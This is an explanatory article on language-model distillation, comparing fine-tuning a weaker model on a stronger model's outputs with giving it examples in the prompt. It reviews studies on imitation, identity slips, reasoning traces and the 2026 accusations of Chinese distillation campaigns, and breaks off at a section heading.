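# Can a Weaker Language Model Learn a Stronger One's Abilities? Fine-Tuning on Its Outputs Compared with Examples in the Prompt

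## What happens when one language model learns from another?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and on its prompt, the text a user gives it to continue. Models differ widely in ability and price. A small model is cheap to run, and its owner can keep it on local hardware, so it would be useful to pass some of a strong model's ability to a weaker one. The stronger model is called the teacher and the weaker one the student.

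One language model (the student) can learn from another (the teacher) in two ways. Distillation is any training of the student on the teacher's outputs, and it changes the student's weights. Alternatively, a user can put the teacher's worked answers in the student's prompt as examples, without any training. Researchers disagree about how much ability the student gains either way, partly because they use the same name for different things they measure.

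### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 such steps. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product over the steps:

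$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{n} P_\theta(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y_n$ for the $n$-th token of the answer. Someone who wants different answers to the same question can change either the weights or the text to the right of the bar.

A model does better on hard problems if it first writes out its working, which is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. As the programmer Armin Ronacher points out, a trace is just text that the model writes into a scratchpad before its final answer. The teacher's trace can therefore be used as training data or in a prompt, like any other text.

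### Changing the weights

Imitation is supervised fine-tuning of the student on text the teacher wrote. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, set out the usual procedure for reasoning tasks. The teacher answers a collection of questions whose correct answers are on file, writing a reasoning trace each time. The researchers throw away every solution that ends in a wrong answer. Each surviving pair of task and solution is a demonstration, and training adjusts the student's weights to make the following number, the loss, as small as possible over all of them:

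$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n} \log P_\theta(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

To compute the loss, we take the logarithm of the probability the student assigned to each token in the teacher's solution, add these logarithms up and flip the sign. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The sum normally covers only the solution. In *SODA* (2026), for instance, the standard recipe masks the prompt tokens, so the student isn't trained to write questions.

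At each position, the loss raises the score of the teacher's token in proportion to one minus the probability the student already gave it. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) describes the update the same way. Passages the student would have produced anyway therefore hardly change it, while unfamiliar ones change it a lot, whether they contain a new method of proof or an opening phrase the teacher favours. The loss has no term for whether the answer is correct, so correctness affects training only through the filter applied beforehand.

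Imitation also creates a mismatch between training and use, because the student learns to continue from the teacher's earlier tokens but later must continue from its own, including any mistakes. Training on text the teacher wrote is called off-policy distillation. On-policy distillation is meant to remove the mismatch by having the student write the text and using the teacher's token probabilities to correct it.

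### Changing the prompt

The second route puts the same demonstrations in front of the question and leaves $\theta$ alone. With $k$ demonstrations $d_1, \dots, d_k$, the student now generates from

$$P_\theta(y \mid d_1, \dots, d_k, x)$$

The resulting change in behaviour is called in-context learning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported the first large test of it, using GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. The prompt typically held between 10 and 100 demonstrations, as many as fitted within GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with as many as fitted. These demonstrations came from existing datasets, not from a stronger model, but the mechanism is the same whoever wrote them.

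The practical differences from imitation follow from where the demonstrations end up. In the prompt, they take up space and computing time on every question, and their number has a ceiling. Brown and colleagues put the usual diet of fine-tuning at thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. On the other hand, in-context learning leaves nothing behind. Delete the demonstrations and the student is exactly the model it was, so it cannot have lost an old ability for good. (Context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it, or a teacher, behaves with that prompt, crosses from this route to the other.)

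A model given examples in its prompt may not be "learning" from them. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether GPT-3 picked up new tasks from its prompt or only recognised patterns it had met in training. The answer matters for a weak student because, if the examples only trigger recognition, they can bring out only abilities the student already had.

### The teacher's text and the teacher's probabilities

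Imitation trains the student on the tokens the teacher wrote, while a richer kind of distillation trains it on the probabilities the teacher assigned to the possible tokens. Suppose that, at one position in a solution, the teacher gives "so" a probability of 60%, "hence" 30% and "thus" 10%. The finished text contains only one of these words, but a student trained on the probabilities gets all three and their proportions.

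The loss for this kind of training measures how far the student's distribution lies from the teacher's at each position. A common choice is the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, where $v$ runs over the vocabulary and $P_T$ and $P_S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities:

$$\sum_{v} P_T(v) \log \frac{P_T(v)}{P_S(v)}$$

If only the written token is visible, the best available stand-in for $P_T$ assigns a probability of one to that token and zero to all others. The sum then reduces to minus the log of the student's probability for the written token, which is the imitation loss again. Lu points out that over very many samples the two methods aim at the same target, since the teacher draws its tokens from its own distribution. In principle, they differ in how much the student learns from each token. The targets are no longer the same when someone filters the samples, as the recipe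 above does by discarding wrong answers.

To train on the teacher's probabilities, the trainer must be able to read them, and both models must split text into the same tokens so that their distributions can be lined up. Kajitsuka and colleagues say text-only training dominates for reasoning traces because proprietary models often don't expose their probabilities and model families use different tokenizers. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) calls distillation white-box if the trainer has access to the teacher's internals or token probabilities, and black-box if the trainer has only the teacher's text, as with GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5.

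OpenAI's interface gives customers only part of what a model produces. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* lists an option that returns the log probability of each token in a reply, which is far less than a distribution over the whole vocabulary. The page also warns that support for options varies, particularly on newer reasoning models. A user in the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message that such a request can trigger, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." OpenAI also withholds some of the text. Its developer guide *Reasoning models* says that customers are billed for reasoning tokens but can see only a summary of them. Someone who wants to imitate such a model's reasoning therefore has only its final answers and these summaries to work from.

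### How much of the gap?

Take an invented case. On some test the student scores 40 and the teacher 80. After imitation the student scores 60. It now has 75% of the teacher's score, and a press release could put it that way. But it had 50% of the teacher's score before anyone trained it. The share of the gap closed is the student's gain divided by the original difference between the two models:

$$\frac{60 - 40}{80 - 40} = 50\%$$

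A student that started at 60 and learned nothing would also have 75% of the teacher's score, but its share of the gap closed would be zero. That share becomes erratic, however, when the two models start with similar scores. If the student starts at 78 and the teacher scores 80, a one-point gain by chance counts as half the gap.

Kajitsuka and colleagues found that earlier comparisons of teachers had reported students' scores only after distillation, leaving out their starting scores. They reran those experiments on five mathematics benchmarks, with students from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and included the starting scores. In most configurations, the training had made the student worse.

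How much a student model appears to have learned depends partly on the test. In-distribution tasks resemble the training examples, while out-of-distribution tasks differ from them in kind or difficulty. If a student trains on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, then new puzzles of the same size are in-distribution, while harder puzzles and history quizzes are out-of-distribution. The boundary between the two is not sharp, and researchers set it to suit their question.

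Suppose the score of the student in the invented case on an unrelated test also fell from 50 before training to 46 after. This drop on tasks outside the training data is called forgetting. It should be reported alongside the 50% figure, which doesn't measure it. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained students with one billion weights on the token probabilities of teachers with eight billion, in medicine, science and Countdown. With the forward divergence given above, average accuracy on the trained tasks was between 71% and 73% at both learning rates tested (the learning rate sets the size of each change to the weights). But across all their set-ups, the mean score on seven out-of-distribution benchmarks moved by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher one.

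A four-point drop in a test score doesn't show how many answers changed. On a test of 100 questions, the model might have lost four correct answers and gained none, or lost twenty and gained sixteen. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore count changes question by question, reasoning that recalling one fact does not make up for losing another. They also subtract the effect of luck, which is large on multiple-choice tests. If two models guess at random between two options, the first will be right and the second wrong on about a quarter of the questions, which would look like forgetting. They caution that a model may retain knowledge after training even if the old prompt no longer draws it out. For example, they describe models specialised for programming that respond to a question about a US president and then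 continue into code, which makes the answer hard to extract.

### A higher score or a new ability?

Models answer with an element of chance, so the same student may fail a problem on one try and solve it on the next. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a single try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and

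$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If a model is right on 10% of tries at a problem, its pass@64 is $1 - 0.9^{64}$, or about 99.9%. Training that raises its success rate to 20% doubles its single-try score, but 64 tries would nearly always have produced the answer before training too, so the student has only become more reliable at something it could already do. If the success rate $p$ is zero before training, no number of tries helps, so raising it above zero means the student has learned to do something new.

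The formula applies to one problem at a time, so a benchmark average isn't enough to calculate pass@64. A student that averages 10% could have a one-in-ten chance on every problem, which gives a pass@64 of 99.9%, or it could always solve a tenth of the problems and no others, which gives 10%. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, give an example in which the ranking of two models reverses with more tries. One model solves three questions with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.003, and the other solves each with probability 0.5. The first model wins on single tries, by 60% to 50%, but with 256 tries it reaches about 85% and the second reaches practically 100%.

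Pass@k can overstate a model's ability because enough guesses will hit many answers. On a four-option question, blind guessing gets pass@64 to practically 100%, so the measure is informative only where answers are hard to guess. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at $k = 32$ for this reason. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used much larger $k$ and checked the working by hand. Of 25 school-mathematics problems that an untrained model solved on fewer than 5% of tries, 24 had at least one correct answer with sound working. This suggests that the model wasn't only guessing on those problems, though on a harder competition set the count was five out of six.

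By this measure, two students that start from the same model can look quite different. Kim and colleagues trained a mathematics model of 1.5 billion weights on a stronger model's correct solutions, but only for questions the student had already solved at least once in 256 tries. (They call such questions in-distribution, a different use of the term from the one above.) The student's single-try score on 500 competition problems rose from 60% to 68%, but as $k$ grew, the starting model caught up with it and then overtook it. They compared this student with a public one that DeepSeek had built from the same starting model, using 800,000 responses from its stronger model, R1. On the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, pass@256 was 56.7% for the starting model and 70.0% for DeepSeek's student. Giving the starting model 512 tries did not raise its score.

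Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends what a student can solve only when it adds knowledge the student lacked. Their experiment is consistent with that conclusion but does not isolate the effect of new knowledge. The student they trained themselves was given at most 30,000 solutions, from a different teacher, so the amount and source of the data changed along with its novelty. The AIME also has only 30 problems a year, so the difference between 56.7% and 70.0% is four problems.

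## Does a student gain the teacher's knowledge or only its manner?

Kim and colleagues' conclusion assumes that a teacher's text can add knowledge to a student. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested small public models trained on ChatGPT's answers and concluded that they had learned its style but very little of its knowledge. In 2023 many developers of such models had taken for granted that training on ChatGPT's answers could add knowledge, and the makers of one, Vicuna, claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. The models in the study are now several generations old, but the result is easier to interpret than most because the researchers measured style and knowledge separately in the same students.

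### ChatGPT's imitators in 2023

The students were GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, and two versions of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion. All three were base models, meaning they had gone through pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text, but had not been trained to follow instructions. The researchers gathered demonstrations from ChatGPT answers that people had already posted online. These included about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from chat servers. The researchers varied the amount of training text from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

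About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated about 70% of the largest student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Because that figure includes ties, it means the two models were close to parity, not that raters preferred the student. If raters called 40% of pairs equal, for example, ChatGPT would score 70% against itself. The trends were the same when GPT-4 judged the answers instead, though it favoured ChatGPT slightly more.

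The students did much worse on tests with fixed answers. Gudibande and colleagues used MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), Natural Questions (factual questions that Wikipedia can answer), HumanEval (short programming problems) and GSM8K (school mathematics). On all four, students trained on the broad collection scored about the same as the base model before fine-tuning, or lower, and adding more demonstrations did not raise their scores.

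To find out what the crowd workers had been responding to, the researchers measured style directly. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, LLaMA before imitation training did the same 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, the student did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% rate for a second answer from ChatGPT. Much of the change came early, and after 20 million tokens GPT-4 judged 99% of the student's answers authoritative in tone, up from 57%.

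One prompt asked how actor-critic algorithms, a family of learning algorithms, improve on an older algorithm, REINFORCE. ChatGPT and the student both wrote an overview, a numbered list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the student's was completely wrong. A crowd worker who doesn't know the subject has little chance of telling which answer is correct. The researchers had removed programming prompts because crowd workers couldn't judge the answers reliably.

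The change in manner had some value. The base models often failed to follow instructions, but they stayed on task after fine-tuning on ChatGPT's outputs. The students also wrote less toxic text, because they copied ChatGPT's habit of declining certain requests.

### Imitating one task

Gudibande and colleagues also trained students to imitate ChatGPT on one task each. For factual questions, they had ChatGPT write 6,000 examples in the style of Natural Questions. For summarising, they collected its summaries of 200,000 online posts and then tested the students on news articles. The summary score counts the words a student's summary shares with a reference summary.

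| Student | Demonstrations | Natural Questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | None | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | Broad collection | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | Single task | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion weights | None | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion weights | Broad collection | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion weights | Single task | 27 | 33.6 |
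| ChatGPT | | 31 | 39.9 |

On Natural Questions, the 6,000 examples closed 36% of the gap for the smaller student and 64% for the larger one. The broad collection had more than ten times as many examples, yet it widened the gap for both students. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that copying one behaviour is far more feasible than copying a whole model.

The summarising results are less consistent with that conclusion. For the smaller student, broad imitation closed 37% of the gap, nearly as much as the 40% from training on summaries alone. For the larger student, broad imitation closed 27% and training on summaries alone closed 50%. Summarising may depend less on stored facts, since the article supplies them, and more on following the prompt.

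It is also odd that training on 6,000 questions helped with other questions, since the 6,000 can hardly have contained the answers to most of the test. The scoring may partly explain this, because Natural Questions gives credit only for an answer that matches the reference exactly. A student trained on conversations might know the answer but fail by putting it in a full sentence, while one trained on questions in the test's style would have learned the expected form. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that the broad students' losses came from a mismatch between conversational training data and the tests. If so, some of the apparent gain in knowledge from single-task imitation was knowledge LLaMA already had, now given in a form that the scorer accepts.

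A better base model helped more than extra demonstrations did. Scores on all four tests and ratings from crowd workers and GPT-4 rose steadily from the smallest student to the largest. The researchers used size as a stand-in for quality, but GPT-2 is older than LLaMA and had different pretraining data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

### Why facts cost more than style

Training with the imitation loss raises the probability of the teacher's tokens in the same way whether they express a fact or a habit of style. The difference is how often the data repeats each one.

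Imagine a collection of 100,000 demonstrations, half of which open with an overview and continue with a list. Training pushes the student toward that layout 50,000 times, and the layout suits almost any question. Now suppose that one demonstration mentions that a minor composer was born in Graz. Training raises the probability of "Graz" after that question, perhaps enough for the student to remember it. But this gives the student no help with the birthplace of any other composer. Each fact needs its own support, either in the demonstrations or in pretraining, where a well-known fact may turn up on thousands of pages in different words. (Methods lie somewhere in between, since one method can solve many problems, and reasoning traces are an attempt to pass them on.)

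This is roughly how Gudibande and colleagues explain their results. ChatGPT had learned far more from the web than LLaMA had, and the imitation data was perhaps a thousandth the size of the pretraining data. They follow the view of John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has.

The composer example also shows a possible danger. If the student hasn't learned where he was born, training on ChatGPT's answer teaches it to name a town anyway. ChatGPT was recalling a fact, but the student is guessing when it gives the same answer. The town's name is useful for only one question, while the habit of confidently naming a town carries over to every composer. Gudibande and colleagues take this argument from Schulman, Leo Gao and Yoav Goldberg, and draw the awkward conclusion that developers may want to avoid imitating better models because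 their answers contain facts the student hasn't learned.

Their experiments don't settle whether this happens. The drop on Natural Questions fits the argument, but exact-match scoring could also explain it, and the wrong answer about actor-critic is a single case. A direct test would keep the style of the demonstrations fixed, vary the share of facts the student doesn't know, and count the false statements the student makes after training. If the argument is right, the problem is hard to avoid. A trainer could keep only the demonstrations whose facts the student already knows, but then the teacher would add no new facts.

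### Taking on the teacher's name

Language models sometimes give the wrong answer when a user asks which model they are. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, sometimes identifies itself as Claude, the name of Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes identifies itself as DeepSeek when the question is in Chinese. Many people take these errors as a sign that one company trained its model on another's output.

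Zhong (2026), in *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, tested how easily imitation leads a student to identify itself as its teacher. Zhong collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from each of six teachers, removed every item that mentioned a model or an AI company, and fine-tuned a range of open models on the rest. As a control, Zhong also fine-tuned the same models on answers written by people. Zhong then asked each student 22 questions about its identity, such as "who do you work for lol", eight times each.

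OLMo-3-32B, a base model, claimed to be Claude in 2.8% of its replies after training on the human answers and in 52.8% after training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers. With GPT-4o as the teacher, claims to be GPT rose from 45.5% in the control to 70.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 had about the same effect as Sonnet 4, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 had little effect on this student. Results were uneven for models already trained as assistants. Zhong trained each student only once per teacher, so the small differences could be chance, but a rise of 50 points is hard to explain by chance.

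Nothing in the training data named the teacher, so the student must have got the name from somewhere else. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier described "subliminal learning", in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated data. But their theorem requires the student and the teacher to start from the same initial weights, and most of Zhong's pairs came from different companies. Zhong proposes a simpler explanation. The web is now full of text by AI models, often labelled with the model's name, and this text is in the students' pretraining data. From it, students learn to associate Claude's writing style with the name "Claude". Fine-tuning a student on text in that style then makes it more likely to use the name as well. In support of this, the effect was larger in base models with more recent pretraining data. Students also tended to name older, much-discussed models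 from the teacher's family rather than the teacher itself.

To test whether style was responsible, Zhong had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, rewrite Claude's answers in the style of a caveman ("Me talk place names by country"). The effect almost disappeared in two of three students. The third, DeepSeek-V3.1, kept 28 points of a 66-point rise, so the content of the answers seems to have mattered too. However, the rewriting changed the author of the text as well as its style, which complicates the comparison.

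A follow-up experiment separated the two. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered 1,000 questions while imitating one of the others, and three students trained on the results. On average, the students' own writing moved 10.6 percentage points toward the imitated model, according to a classifier trained to tell the teachers apart, but their claims to be that model rose by only 0.3 points compared with training on the writer's ordinary answers. Claims to belong to the real writer's family stayed 17.7 points above the control with human answers. Some feature of the text other than the style the classifier detected seems to carry the identity, but the experiment did not show which. DeepSeek-V3.1 was again an exception. When it trained on Gemini's imitation of Claude, the balance of its claims shifted from Gemini toward Claude, by 28.4 points if Gemini's prompt had named Claude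 and by 15.9 if the prompt had only shown samples of Claude's answers.

A student can adopt the teacher's name without adopting its opinions. Zhong trained a large Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, on Claude's answers until it called itself Claude 40.3% of the time. Zhong then asked the model 20 questions on politically sensitive Chinese topics. It still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five answers about the island, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 called Taiwan's status "complex and contested."

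These results make identity slips poor evidence that a company has copied a rival. OLMo-3-32B claimed to be GPT in about a quarter of its replies before any fine-tuning, and a thousand harmless answers can change the name a model gives. Later training can suppress the slips, so a model that gets its own name right may still have learned from a rival's output.

### Do billions of tokens change the verdict?

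Gudibande and colleagues thought a weak student might match ChatGPT broadly if someone collected a far larger and more varied set of answers, closer in size to pretraining data. They doubted that this would be worth the effort.

In a joint cybersecurity advisory in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges. Anthropic had made a similar accusation in February, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had sent Claude more than 16 million requests through more than 24,000 fake accounts, according to Just Security.

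Collections with billions of tokens have at least ten times as much data as Gudibande and colleagues used. But developers now commonly pretrain on trillions of tokens, so the ratio of imitation data to pretraining data is still around one to a thousand. If that ratio is what limits broad imitation, these collections are still far too small to remove the limit.

They may not need to, because much of this activity looks like single-task imitation repeated many times. The agencies believe the companies were after abilities that include legal work, software engineering, customer-service dialogue and "agentic functions", meaning carrying out tasks with tools. Reuters found the same pattern when it reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents for a story that AsiaOne published in 2026 as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*. In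 a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. In a 2026 project, researchers at the same university and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems, and trained a smaller model to do that one job. Reuters judges that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities but can preserve selected skills in a cheaper one.

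Students now also start from far stronger base models, such as Qwen2.5-72B instead of LLaMA-13B. Gudibande and colleagues found that the base model mattered most, so a 2026 student that comes close to its teacher would not contradict their finding.

### Main cause or one factor among several?

People disagree about how much of China's recent progress these collections explain. The three agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, argues in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that distillation lets foreign developers erode the lead that American export controls on chips are supposed to protect.

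The agencies infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That is weak support, because the amount of text the companies collected doesn't show how much it improved their models. Some of the dates are also puzzling. The agencies write that DeepSeek used outputs from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. Neither can have contributed to the original R1, which came out in January 2025, though they could have contributed to later versions of DeepSeek's models.

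There was a similar argument over Kimi K3, which the agencies say Moonshot trained on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a sarcastic reply from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who pointed out that Fable 5 went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15. Two weeks might be enough for a last round of fine-tuning, but not for building a frontier model from scratch. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert also thinks that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher, although it could help later models.

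Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. A developer at the AI company Zyphra makes a technical case for this view in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), arguing that a teacher's answers mostly get a student started and that the large gains come afterwards, from reinforcement learning. In that stage, the student attempts problems itself and a program rewards the correct attempts. DeepSeek's R1 paper showed that reinforcement learning can work on a base model without any worked examples first, though less efficiently. The Zyphra developer adds that Western companies get worked solutions from human experts, through data providers that earn billions of dollars, and suspects that Chinese companies distil because it is cheaper, not because they lack experts.

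Lambert agrees that imitation comes first. A typical fine-tuning collection has about a million prompts. He thinks a teacher's answers are most useful when a student enters a field where it is far behind, such as research-level physics. After that, developers still have to generate and filter more data and do a lot of reinforcement learning. As this later work has grown, imitation has contributed a smaller share of the final performance.

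I don't expect any public number to settle this, because nobody outside these companies can train the same model with and without the teacher's text. The R1 result shows that a model can learn to reason without distillation, but distillation could still save months.

 tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, settle for calling its influence "plausibly significant", which is about as far as the public evidence goes.

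### What the text leaves out

Collected text also lacks the teacher's token probabilities, which is another reason to doubt that it can transfer a whole model. A company that buys answers from a rival's chatbot gets little more than the text. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* therefore suggests that "synthetic data" describes the current practice better. Popular accounts can obscure this difference by describing a student that learns from the probabilities, as Wright (2026) does in *What Is AI Model Distillation?*

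A contributor to the forum of the AI developer Nous Research argues in *Thoughts on knowledge distillation* that the teacher's full probabilities are well worth having. Google used them in pretraining its Gemma and Gemini Flash models, which the contributor ranks among the best of their size, whereas OpenAI's interface returned at most the five most likely tokens at each position. Google's models are the closest example here to the pretraining-scale imitation that Gudibande and colleagues had in mind, but Google had access to its own teacher's probabilities.

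A rough calculation shows how much less a sample contains. Suppose the teacher gives a certain word a probability of 10%. Someone who can see only the teacher's text has to estimate that figure by sampling the same position again and again. With $n$ samples, the typical error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{n}}$$

Reducing the sampling error to one percentage point takes 900 samples, whereas someone with access to the probabilities can read the value directly. In practice, a student doesn't have to estimate the probabilities at each position separately, because it learns from many similar positions. Lu's argument about large samples implies that a student without the probabilities needs more samples to imitate the teacher, but won't necessarily imitate it less well in the end.

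For facts, how much information the teacher's text leaves out depends on how the teacher's probabilities are spread. If the teacher gives "Graz" a probability of 99%, the written word contains nearly everything the student could learn from that position. If it gives "Graz" 40% and "Linz" 35%, the text still includes only one of the towns, and a student trained on it gets no information about how close the two probabilities were.

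## Can a smaller model learn to reason from a stronger model's worked solutions?

Training a smaller model on a stronger model's reasoning traces is meant to teach it methods it could reuse on new problems. Since January 2025, several groups have reported large gains from this training, but researchers disagree about whether the smaller model learns to reason or starts using an ability it already had.

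### How to distil a reasoning trace

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, followed a typical procedure. They started with public collections of competition mathematics and programming problems. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, graded the difficulty, and the researchers favoured hard problems because earlier work suggested that models learn more from these. The teacher, a reasoning model called QwQ-32B-Preview, then wrote a trace and an answer for each problem. The researchers checked the mathematical answers against the collections' own answers and tested the code by running it. They then fine-tuned the student with the imitation loss on the traces that passed, about 12,000 in mathematics and 5,000 in programming.

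The check removes every problem the teacher can't solve, so the demonstrations end up easier than the collection they came from. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, kept only problems that every teacher in a series had solved, and the share from the hardest of five levels fell from 30% to 16 or 17%. *HEAL* (2026) describes a way to recover some of the lost problems by using the teacher's uncertainty about the next token to detect where it is stuck, then giving it a hint so that it can finish. Checking final answers also lets through traces with a mistake in the middle.

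A trace gives the student far more to learn from than an answer alone. An AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000, so a student trained only on answers gets at most three digits per problem and must learn to produce them directly from the question. A trace breaks the solution into small steps, each fairly predictable from the text before it. After training, the student can write such steps itself and continue from them. Traces from reasoning models also include what textbooks leave out, such as failed approaches and the checks that showed they had failed.

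That extra material seems to matter. Li and colleagues trained one student on about 4,600 of QwQ's long traces and another on short worked solutions from the original problem collection. Before this training, the student scored 84.8% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Training on the long traces raised this to 89.2%, while training on the short solutions lowered it to 70.4%. On the 2024 AIME, the long traces raised the score from 16.7% to 40.0%, and the short solutions lowered it to 13.3%. The two sets of solutions came from different sources, so they differ in more than length.

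### DeepSeek's students

DeepSeek trained R1 mainly by reinforcement learning, then used it to generate 800,000 samples for fine-tuning smaller models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports on six such models, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, built from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on them, though it expected that to improve them further.

DeepSeek did not publish scores for how these students performed before fine-tuning. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports those scores for two of the students, and it tested the base models and the students in the same way. The last column below shows the share of the gap between the base model and R1 that fine-tuning closed, using DeepSeek's own scores for R1.

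| Student | Test | Before | After | R1 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | AIME 2024 | 11.3 | 28.7 | 79.8 | 25% |
| 1.5 billion weights | MATH-500 | 51.7 | 84.9 | 97.3 | 73% |
| 7 billion weights | AIME 2024 | 20.7 | 52.3 | 79.8 | 53% |
| 7 billion weights | MATH-500 | 64.3 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 90% |

The "before" scores come from base models, which often fail to answer in the expected way. Alibaba's instruction-trained version of the smaller model scored 74.7% on MATH-500, so ordinary instruction training can produce about two thirds of the smaller model's gain on that test. On the AIME, the same version scored only 12.0%, hardly more than the base model. The AIME gains are therefore better evidence that R1's traces added something beyond ordinary instruction training.

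Larger students came closer to R1. The one with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on the AIME. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 62.1% and R1 scored 71.5%. The smallest student beat GPT-4o on the AIME, 28.9% to 9.3%, but lost to it on the science questions, 33.8% to 49.9%, and scored about half as high as GPT-4o on programming.

DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on the 32-billion-weight base model, for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems. This model scored 47.0% on the AIME, far below the distilled student's 72.6%. On MATH-500 the two were close, at 91.6% and 94.3%. Later reinforcement-learning recipes did better from the same base model, but the best one listed in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reached 60.4% on the AIME.

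The comparison is useful to someone who already has a strong teacher. It doesn't show that distillation needs less computing overall, because the student benefits from the reinforcement learning used to train R1, a much larger model. The two methods also work well together. Another group applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight student and raised its AIME score from 55.5% to 69.8%.

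A later comparison from Alibaba's Qwen3 favours a different form of distillation. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), on-policy distillation reached 74.4% on the 2024 AIME in 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning took 17,920 hours.

By 2026, a student may already be a reasoning model, which leaves it less to gain. In *Hide to See* (2026), the students were Qwen3 reasoning models that also accept images, and the teacher had eight billion weights. Distillation raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 24.1 to 31.3 for a student with two billion weights and from 44.1 to 48.7 for one with four billion. The students trained on responses they wrote themselves, so these figures are only loosely comparable with DeepSeek's.

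Fine-tuning a small model on a stronger model's worked solutions can still barely improve its reasoning. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trajectory Imitation*, fine-tuned three small assistants on R1's solutions to problems from a pool of 8,500. The average score on four mathematics tests rose from 42.2 to 42.7 for a Qwen model with seven billion weights, and fell from 23.2 to 22.2 for one with 1.5 billion. DeepSeek had used nearly a hundred times as many demonstrations and started from models specialised in mathematics.

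### Seventeen thousand traces, and then scrambled ones

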